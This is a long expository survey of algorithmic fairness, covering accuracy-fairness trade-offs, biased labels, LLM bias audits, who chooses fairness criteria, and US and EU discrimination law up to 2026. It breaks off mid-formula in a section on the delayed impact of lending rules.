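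Than concludes that even perfectly clean data cannot guarantee fairness, but the theorem does not prove this. It shows only that the ratio of the second group's expected cost to the first group's is at least 1/4, which allows the costs to be equal (a ratio of 1). The conclusion is still plausible, because a sensible learner in the example would make few mistakes about the easy group. Than's claim that strict fairness can require exponentially many cases is also weak. It depends on a minimum value that the paper sets for the first group's cost when calculating the ratio, and the learner in the example does badly whatever that minimum is.

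### Criteria that defeat other goals

A college might accept some loss of accuracy in return for a more diverse class. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) showed that several fairness criteria can leave it with both fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Suppose the college has limited places, and everyone with a say in its policy wants more graduates but they differ in how much they also value admitting people from an underrepresented group. For almost every possible population of applicants, if a policy satisfies the criterion, there is another policy that all of these people would prefer. The same holds for ordinary equalized odds.

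The improved entry test gives a small example. To equalise error rates, the college admitted 500 people from group A, including about 62 who had failed the test, while turning away others who had passed. It also admitted the 320 people from group B who had passed. Of these 820 students, 560 completed the course. If the college had instead admitted 480 people from group A who had passed, the same 320 from group B, and another 20 from group B who had failed, about 593 would have completed the course. The class would have been the same size, with 20 more students from group B.

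The general proof uses the fact that an efficient policy admits the most promising applicants in each group, and so has one threshold per group. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates means that one group's threshold determines the others, and the number of places then fixes them all. The thresholds can't also be adjusted to equalize admission rates among people who would not graduate, so those rates match only by coincidence, as they did with the original entry test. The theorem assumes that applicants' prospects vary continuously, which rules out perfect prediction.

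The result also applies only to people who care about graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks the college owes equally capable applicants the same chance of admission, whatever their group, might still prefer equal error rates. The result is therefore a strong reason not to adopt equalized odds as a way of increasing diversity, but a much weaker reason not to value equalized odds for its own sake.

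Causal criteria that limit the influence of race on decisions can be even more restrictive. Suppose an admissions committee sees only race and a test score, and wants to remove the part of race's influence that comes from unequal access to test preparation. Path-specific fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to stay the same, on average, if race had affected the score differently along that path. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that if such a difference could have turned any score into any other, the committee must admit everyone with the same probability.

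This is because the criterion applies even to the applicant with the highest chance of admission. That chance must equal a weighted average of the chances of people in the other group, where each person's weight is how likely the applicant was to have had that person's score. The average can equal the highest chance only if everyone in the other group has that chance. The chance of anyone else in the applicant's own group is also an average over the other group, so all applicants must have the same chance. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could use age but still not test scores.

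The conclusion fails if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, as in the earlier model X = G + U. The college could then set thresholds that differ by that amount and still admit people based on their results. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

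## Measured costs and the problem of biased labels

Estimates of the losses from fairness constraints vary widely. In the Broward County and credit-score studies described earlier, some constraints noticeably increased violent crime or reduced profits. Other researchers found losses too small to notice, and in property taxation accuracy and fairness usually improve together. In all of these estimates, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded label. If the label is biased, a constraint that reduces measured accuracy may increase true accuracy.

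### Programmes with limited places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) reported some of the smallest losses in accuracy from making models fairer, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They had built models for three public agencies, each of which could reach only some of the people or buildings that needed attention. A county in Kansas offered mental health care to people at risk of returning to jail, San Jose inspected apartment buildings, and El Salvador's education ministry supported pupils likely to drop out. For a fourth project, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations, to find requests likely to go unfunded.

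| Project | Cases in the data | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 61,192 people | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing safety | 4,593 properties | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer areas |
| School dropout | 801,242 pupils | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
| Classroom funding | 210,310 requests | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and other schools |

The researchers measured accuracy by the positive predictive value of the list, and fairness by whether the true positive rate was the same in each group (equal opportunity). To equalise the rates, they gave each group its own cut-off but kept the total number of places fixed. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to.

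Before the adjustment, the disparities were large. In the Kansas project, white people who would return to jail were 40 to 100% more likely to be on the list than Black people who would. The adjustment brought the two groups close to parity. In all four projects, it changed the positive predictive value by less than one percentage point. The small size of these changes is better evidence that the adjustment had little effect on that value than a lack of statistical significance would be, because each project had only five to ten test periods.

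Equalising the rates can lose very few true positives when the people swapped have similar risks. Suppose everyone on a list of 500 has a risk of at least 45%, and equalising the rates means moving 40 places from one group to the other. The groups' cut-offs might then be 47% and 43%. Each move replaces someone with a person whose risk is about 2 points lower on average, so the 40 moves together lose 0.8 of a true positive. If 160 places had to move, the cut-offs would end up about 16 points apart and the list would lose about 13 true positives. The loss grows with the square of the number of places moved, as long as risk falls steadily down the list.

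Removing a large disparity also sacrifices little accuracy when the list is short. If the programme reaches 10% of one group's future detainees and 5% of the other's, the first group is twice as likely to get help, but the gap is only 5 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that more accuracy would be lost if the programme had more places, or if the data predicted one group's outcomes much less well than another's.

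They also tried choosing the best model separately for each group. This worked less well for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the Kansas population, probably because a model that looks best on a small group often does so by luck. One published method of training with a fairness constraint did no better than ordinary training once they took the 500 highest scores. The method equalises error rates at its own threshold, and the budget imposes a different one.

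### Property taxes

American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared these estimates with the prices of 26 million homes sold between 2018 and 2023 in 95% of counties. In nearly all of these counties, the estimates were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. This made the tax regressive, meaning that owners of cheap homes paid a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive homes did.

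Much of the problem comes from a lack of information. An assessor who knows little about two homes worth $100,000 and $300,000 might value them at $150,000 and $250,000, because predictions from poor data stay close to the average. Better data would spread the estimates out, making them more accurate and less regressive.

Smith and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, for each of 2,059 counties, they trained one model on three features of each home and another on all the features they had. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. Second, they added public census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing estimates. This changed both measures significantly in only 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of these.

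Even here, accuracy does not guarantee fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects a valuation that was too high, so appeals can make the estimates more accurate overall while also making the tax more regressive.

The study is good evidence that many counties could improve accuracy and fairness at once. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based models. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the study is weaker evidence about counties whose models are already good. The result also depends on the fairness measure. Smith and colleagues looked for errors that fall unevenly on cheap and expensive homes, and accurate estimates remove such errors. Demographic parity, however, conflicts even with perfect prediction when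 base rates differ.

Better information can also help in lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender and found that the lender's score, which did not use race or sex, led to inaccurate loan prices. Scores rebuilt to include both were calibrated for every racial and ethnic group and for men and women. Using them would have raised interest rates for men and left women's unchanged.

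### Why the estimates differ

The measured cost depends heavily on the fairness criterion. With the same credit scores, demographic parity cost Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender about four times as much as equal opportunity. Demographic parity costs more when the gap in base rates is larger, because more decisions have to change.

The number of places also matters, but fixing it does not by itself keep the loss from fairness small. The rules tested in Broward County also had to detain a fixed share of defendants, 30%, yet violent crime rose by several percent. El Salvador could support only about 3% of each year's pupils. The results are also reported in different units. If a positive predictive value of 50% falls by one point, the number of people correctly chosen falls by 2%, so the same loss sounds larger as a percentage.

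Smith and colleagues started from poor estimates and added data, while the Broward study kept the data and model fixed and changed only the thresholds. An institution can therefore make its decisions fairer without a trade-off when it improves its model, but face one when it later tries to make them fairer still with the same information.

### Estimating the best possible trade-off

A loss of accuracy is unavoidable only if no model could do better. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best achievable trade-off from soft labels, which give each person's probability of a positive label instead of a yes or no.

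Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule predicts whichever outcome is more likely for each person. If a person's probability of the outcome is c, the rule is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. For five people with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chances of a mistake are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 22%. No model with the same information can have a lower expected error rate.

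With a constraint, the best rule has a different threshold for each group. For demographic parity, the thresholds are

1/2 + λ/(2π_A) for group A, and 1/2 − λ/(2π_B) for group B

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population and λ sets how far the rule gives up accuracy for parity. The method tries different values of λ, uses the soft labels to calculate the error rate and the remaining unfairness at each, and joins the results into a curve.

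In the college example, each group is half of the applicants, so the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. At λ = 0.3 they are 0.8 and 0.2. The college admits everyone in group B who passed the entry test, and it makes no difference to this weighted objective how many of group A's passers it admits, because their chance of completing the course is exactly 0.8. Admitting 320 of them achieves parity with the 508 mistakes calculated earlier. (The published method assumes that probabilities vary continuously, so that such ties do not occur.)

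Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, images that many people had labelled, and American income data. At a given level of unfairness, their estimated error was lower than the error of three established fairness methods. A fourth method sometimes gave a lower figure, but it calculates a different bound that a real classifier may be unable to reach. When a method's error is well above their estimate, at least part of the accuracy it appears to lose to fairness is lost because of the method itself.

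The estimate depends on the quality of the soft labels. For the income data, these came from a logistic regression, and if that model missed useful information, the estimated limit is too pessimistic. The limit also applies only to the information already collected, so a county assessor could not have used it to learn what census data could add.

### Equally accurate models

Models trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still treat groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose each of two models chooses 500 people for a programme, 250 of whom need it. Group A has 2,000 people who need the programme and group B has 1,000.

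| | In need and chosen, group A | In need and chosen, group B | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 200 | 50 | 10% and 5% |
| Second model | 170 | 80 | 8.5% and 8% |

Switching from the first model to the second removes most of the disparity without reducing accuracy, so a legal duty to look for less discriminatory models need not be a burden.

This is consistent with the theory of the frontier. If two models give people different scores but have the same mean squared error, the average of their scores has a lower error, by a quarter of the mean squared difference between them, so neither model was the best possible. Even with the best possible model, a designer can swap people just above a cut-off with people just below it with almost no loss of accuracy.

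However, a search may not find a fair model. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a wide range of models for the Kansas project, and in the period they examined most closely, every model had a significant racial disparity until the researchers adjusted the cut-offs. On average, the adjustment lowered the positive predictive value by 0.06 percentage points.

### A health score that predicted spending

All these comparisons depend on the label. The best-known case of a badly chosen label is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study did not use race, and it predicted how much a patient's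 care would cost the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The score was roughly calibrated by race as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

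The health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and many Black patients have less trust in doctors. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

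They then trained three models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. The table shows what share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions belonged to the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
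| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last model is the most accurate of the three when accuracy is measured by illness, but anyone who measured it by cost would conclude that the model had given up accuracy to include more Black patients. The racial make-up of the group also varied much more across the three models than their performance did.

Doctors, who made the final decision for many patients, corrected little of the problem. Of the people they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

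The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint.

Illness is also an imperfect label. Doctors record a chronic condition only if they see the patient, so the count may miss conditions in people with poor access to care. The sickest patients are also not always the ones a programme helps most. But the tests of blood pressure and blood sugar show the same pattern as the diagnoses. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method for choosing among possible labels. Its developers tested the method on this case with a sample of only 1,024 patients,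 and it can help only when someone has recorded a better label.

### Arrests and missing outcomes

Courts often have no better label than arrests. Uneven policing can distort the fairness checks as well as the predictions. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 300 people in each commit a crime. The police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first group and 30% in the second. A perfect predictor of crime would flag exactly the 300 offenders in each group. An auditor who used arrests as the label would calculate these rates:

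| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and arrested | 180 | 90 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 120 | 210 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 15% | 23% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |

The predictor makes no mistakes, but it would seem biased against the less policed group by both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. Removing this apparent bias would mean flagging innocent people in the more heavily policed group or failing to flag offenders in the other.

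Outcomes can also be missing because of earlier decisions. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge releases the defendant, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants with identical records, and half of each group would be rearrested if released. In group A, judges release everybody, and 50% are rearrested. In group B, judges detain 40 people because of something they notice in court that isn't recorded, and 30 of the 40 would have been rearrested. Of the 60 released, 20 are rearrested, or 33%. A model trained on the outcomes of released defendants would rate group B as less risky than group A, although 50% of each group would be rearrested if everybody were released.

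The college avoided this problem by admitting everyone for a year, which a court or a bank can seldom do. A partial remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely appear in the data. Smith and colleagues had prices only for homes that had been sold, so in ten counties they gave more weight to sales in areas where few homes sell. All but one of their estimates kept the same direction, and 80% kept their statistical significance. Such weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as whatever the judges noticed.

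### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

If the labels are biased against one group, a fairness constraint might undo some of the damage. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that requiring equal opportunity sometimes undoes all of it, so that the most accurate predictor satisfying this constraint on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor on unbiased data.

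Suppose a firm has 3,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of each group have a strong application. In both groups, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones would do the job well, so the best rule is to hire the strong applicants. But past managers recorded half of group B's good workers as bad.

| Group B | Really good | Recorded as good | Recorded as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
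| 500 strong applicants | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 500 weak applicants | 100 | 50 | 450 |

Most of group B's strong applicants now appear to be bad workers, so a model that minimises recorded mistakes rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejected all of group B would have to reject all of group A too. Hiring the strong applicants satisfies the criterion, since they make up 80% of the recorded good workers in each group (200 of 250 in group B).

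| Rule | Recorded mistakes | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hire strong applicants from group A only | 850 | 1,100 |
| Hire strong applicants from both groups | 950 | 800 |
| Hire nobody | 1,750 | 2,000 |

A researcher who used the recorded labels would report that the constraint had caused 100 extra mistakes, when it had actually prevented 300.

In the general theorem, group B is a share r of the population, and the best rule is wrong with probability η in both groups. A positive case from group B stays in the data with probability β₊ and a negative one with probability β₋. A positive case that stays is recorded as negative with probability ν. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

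(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition means that the best rule makes fewer recorded mistakes than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. These two comparisons are enough because Blum and Stangl show that any fair rule can be adjusted, without adding recorded mistakes, until it departs from the best rule in only one direction and by the same amount in both groups. The number of recorded mistakes then changes linearly with the size of the departure, so it is lowest either at the best rule or at rejecting or accepting everyone. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is.

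The constraint can fail if the disadvantaged group is large. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants from group A and 3,000 from group B, and 60% of group B's good workers are recorded as bad. Measured against these records, the best rule makes 1,340 mistakes and hiring nobody results in only 1,100, so the model would hire nobody.

Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds succeeds if good workers are missing from the data but fails if managers have recorded them as bad. In the example, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so it violates equalized odds. Demographic parity fails when good workers are missing, because the best rule then selects a smaller share of the group B applicants who remain. Giving more weight to group B's positive cases corrects either bias alone but not always both together. If half of the good workers are recorded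 as bad and enough bad workers are missing, the overall share of good workers can look normal, and reweighting then changes nothing.

The strongest assumptions are that the groups have equal true base rates and that the bias is random. If the managers had misrecorded only strong applicants, the best rule of hiring the strong applicants would select 200 of the 300 workers recorded as good in group B, or 67%, and would violate equal opportunity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the theorem to any data distribution, provided the best available classifier is fair and sufficiently robust. But the recorded data cannot show whether two groups are equally qualified and unequally judged.

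### Language models as scorers

A bank can now ask a language model to rate applicants without training it on repayment records. Nobody then has to choose a label, so it may be unclear what the rating predicts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) treats this as a matter of problem formulation, Obermeyer and colleagues' term for turning a vague aim into something a model can predict.

Most of the recent tests compare ratings of invented applicants. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, gave 18 models the same 32 profiles in each of three settings and collected 17,280 ratings from 0 to 100. The profiles differed in sex, race, age, citizenship and education, but not in the finances or work described. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating in every setting, and Black women with degrees had the highest.

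| | White men without degrees | Black women with degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| Hiring | 92.7 | 96.4 |
| Renting a home | 86.6 | 90.2 |

These gaps combine the effects of race, sex and education, so they do not measure racial bias alone. Their effect on decisions depends on the threshold. A lender that required a rating of 70 might treat both groups alike, while one that required 77 might reject most of one group and accept most of the other.

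*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports no significant difference in mortgage approvals between applicants with typically Black names and those with typically white names for Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. The instruction-tuned version approved applicants with higher credit scores more often. The base version approved everyone, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds but doesn't help a bank decide who should get a loan.

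Tests like these show whether a model treats matched applicants alike. They do not measure calibration or error rates by group, the figures at issue in the COMPAS dispute, because invented applicants never repay or default. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) has the same limitation, since it measures the difference in callback rates between résumés that differ in the applicant's apparent race or sex. A researcher could have a language model score a bank's past applicants and compare the scores with whether they repaid, but the bank would know this only for the applicants it lent to.

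## Who chooses the fairness criterion

Judges who use a risk score have most reason to want calibration, defendants who would not reoffend to want few false positives, and future victims to want few false negatives. When base rates differ between groups, no designer can satisfy them all. Designers can't use accuracy to decide whose claim comes first, because the most accurate predictor depends on which criterion it has to meet.

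Choosing a fairness criterion is a social alignment problem, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, because operators usually make the choice but bear little of the resulting harm. When a county jails a harmless defendant, it pays for the cell, but the defendant may lose a job or a home. Operators also have a reason to prefer calibration to equalized odds, because ordinary training often roughly achieves calibration, while enforcing equalized odds can reduce their profits.

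### Objectives, information and principals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) analyses misalignment with the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other aims or know things the principal does not. Here the agent is an AI system, and misalignment can arise along three axes: the system's objectives, the information people have about it, and the principals whose interests count. LaCroix divides the principals into two groups that can overlap: "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use the system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects.

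For a risk score, the objectives axis concerns the label, since rearrest is only a proxy for reoffending. LaCroix's own example is predictive policing, where arrest data create a feedback loop. A model trained on past arrests directs more officers to the neighbourhoods that the police already patrolled most. The officers make more arrests there, which are added to the data.

The information axis covers what people cannot see or check. A county that buys COMPAS does not know its weights. Nobody can verify whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. A score designed for people on probation may also fail without anyone noticing when a county uses it before trial.

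On the principals axis, the company, the county and the judge are shareholders, while defendants, their families and possible victims are stakeholders. LaCroix expects misalignment to be most serious where the two groups are distinct.

Improving a system along one axis may not improve it along another. Publishing COMPAS's weights would reduce secrecy, but it would not settle the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, which already agreed on the counts. If the public voted for equal error rates, the score would still predict arrests rather than crimes. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of continuing governance, and that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it.

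LaCroix goes too far in arguing that, for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is. The reason given is that a reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and the real goal could itself be used to build a better proxy. Something close to this happened with the health score that predicted spending. Obermeyer and colleagues' count of chronic conditions measured the gap imperfectly, but well enough to lead to a better label.

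Critics could object that calling fairness "alignment" makes a conflict over power sound like a mistake in a specification, and that it suggests a predictor will exist and only its settings are open to discussion. LaCroix partly anticipates this by asking whose interests determine whether a system should exist. The paper also discusses power, but mainly as unequal access to information. That seems too narrow, because a defendant who knew every weight in COMPAS still could not change the county's threshold. The objection is a good reason to define social alignment broadly enough that, if the public would rather have no score, no choice of threshold makes the score socially aligned.

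### Operators, regulators, courts and voters

An operator knows its system best and can adjust it quickly, but can also choose whichever criterion the system already meets. A regulator can impose one rule on every operator before anyone suffers harm. Dwork and colleagues gave regulators this role in their proposal for a public similarity metric. But a rule suited to lending may not suit bail, and a new government can reverse the regulator's rule.

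Courts can examine the reasons for a disparity, which no formula does. But they usually act only after the harm has occurred, and claimants need records of people's groups and outcomes, which the operator often holds.

The affected public has a strong claim to decide, but a vote may produce no consistent answer. Suppose defendants, judges and civil rights campaigners have one vote each, and rank three criteria as follows:

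| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Equal error rates | Demographic parity | Calibration |
| Judges | Calibration | Equal error rates | Demographic parity |
| Campaigners | Demographic parity | Calibration | Equal error rates |

Suppose three people vote on fairness criteria in pairs. Equal error rates beat demographic parity by two votes to one, demographic parity beats calibration, and calibration beats equal error rates. Whichever criterion is chosen, a majority would have preferred another. This is the kind of inconsistency behind Arrow's theorem. Even a criterion with clear majority support could be unfair to a small group that bears most of the mistakes.

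Researchers can also ask people what they prefer. For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues recruited 502 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each person compared two models for deciding bail. One model equalised one property across racial groups but not a second, and the other did the reverse. The researchers tested pairs drawn from four properties: accuracy, the false positive rate, outcomes, and whether the model considered race. They also varied which race fared worse.

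Participants in the study tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But on every trade-off, a substantial minority strongly preferred the opposite side. Even when most people thought a model was fair, they did not agree that it was better than a human judge. The study did not test false positive rates against calibration, so its results do not show which side of the COMPAS dispute the public would take.

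The answers also seem to depend on how researchers ask. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause inferred people's criteria from their choices between predictors, and found that demographic parity matched those choices best. Surveys like these can show an operator that its choice of criterion is controversial, but they are a weaker basis for making that choice because most respondents are not people the system will score.

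### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam tried harder than most operators to build a fair system. Its model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications that might need further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model learned from past cases and used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. The city gave them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center.

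The city wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups, an aim close to equal false positive rates. Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, says the first version treated migrants and men unfairly and the city reweighted the training data in response. The register entry then listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, citing the city's own analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

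The pilot on live applications did not confirm this. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women. The bias by sex had therefore reversed. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective and scrapped it.

One possible explanation is the selective labels problem. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so a correction that worked on those cases could fail on new ones. Reweighting to help one group can also shift mistakes onto another.

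The pilot served its purpose by exposing the problem before the city adopted the system permanently. But the city had chosen both the fairness criterion and the project itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had objected to the model, and its objection was not about which error rate to equalise.

### Disparate impact in American law

American law separates disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). Congress wrote the employment version into statute in 1991. A typical case has three steps:

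1. The claimant shows that a practice, such as a test, selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that meets the same need with less impact.

For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 supply the four-fifths rule, the loose form of demographic parity described earlier as the 80% rule. Agencies use it to decide which disparities to examine, not to define what is illegal. The result depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. A firm that accepts 96% of one group and 92% of another passes easily, although it rejects the second group twice as often.

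The second step lets an employer keep unequal selection rates if the test predicts performance. This is closer to calibration, although the statute contains no formula. The third step encourages employers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Equally accurate models can treat groups differently, so such a search may well succeed. The choice is easy when an alternative narrows the disparity without losing accuracy, but the statute does not specify how much accuracy an employer must otherwise give up for a fairer model.

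The law also limits how employers can reduce a disparity. The 1991 statute forbids them to use different cut-offs on employment tests for different races or sexes. An American employer therefore could not use Hardt and colleagues' post-processing with a separate threshold for each race, even to equalise error rates. It would have to find a single rule with a smaller disparity.

### The federal retreat since 2025

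On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The order's stated goal was to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The order directed agencies to give these cases low priority. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, it also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the same standard.

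Agencies then began to change their own rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* quotes the department's reason, that recipients should be judged on "their actual conduct, not on statistical outcomes". The Transportation Department made a similar change in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and HR Dive reports that the Labor Department has too.

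The most important change for credit scores came in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule, effective after 90 days, that ends its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the rule as eliminating a tool for finding unintended bias.

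In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional in employment. It argued that the threat of such claims pushes employers to consider race. Under the opinion, statistics could be used only as evidence of intentional discrimination (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). On this view, no statistical criterion defines discrimination, and a gap in selection rates is at most a reason to look for intent. A lender that used a biased label without meaning to discriminate would not be liable.

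The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. The EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

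These changes concern federal enforcement. Neither an executive order nor an agency's opinion can repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability* warns that new litigation may lead courts to reconsider their precedents, but Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* points out that private claimants and state and local agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases. An employer that stopped checking its selection rates would therefore be taking a risk.

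The EEOC took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website in January 2025, but four states had passed laws on AI in employment by March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). An Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and to publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. These ratios measure demographic parity, but the city does not set a minimum ratio.

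### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 emphasizes procedure more. It classes many of the systems discussed so far as high-risk, including those that score people for credit, jobs, college places, public benefits or the risk of reoffending. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They must also state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and lenders must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

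The Act refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits and does not require demographic parity, equal error rates or calibration. The prohibition includes indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. A developer can therefore choose a criterion but has to be able to defend it.

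One provision makes several criteria easier to apply because it allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Without data on ethnicity, they cannot compare error rates or calibration between ethnic groups.

Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under this proposal, a city could run a model like Smart Check until late 2027 without being subject to the high-risk rules.

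### Choosing by effects

Another way to choose is to ask what each criterion does to the people it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for lending. A borrower who repays gains credit score points, and one who defaults loses points. If ρ is the chance of repayment, c₊ the gain and c₋ the change after a default (a negative number), the expected change in a borrower's score is

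Δ = c₊ × ρ + c₋ × (1 − ρ)

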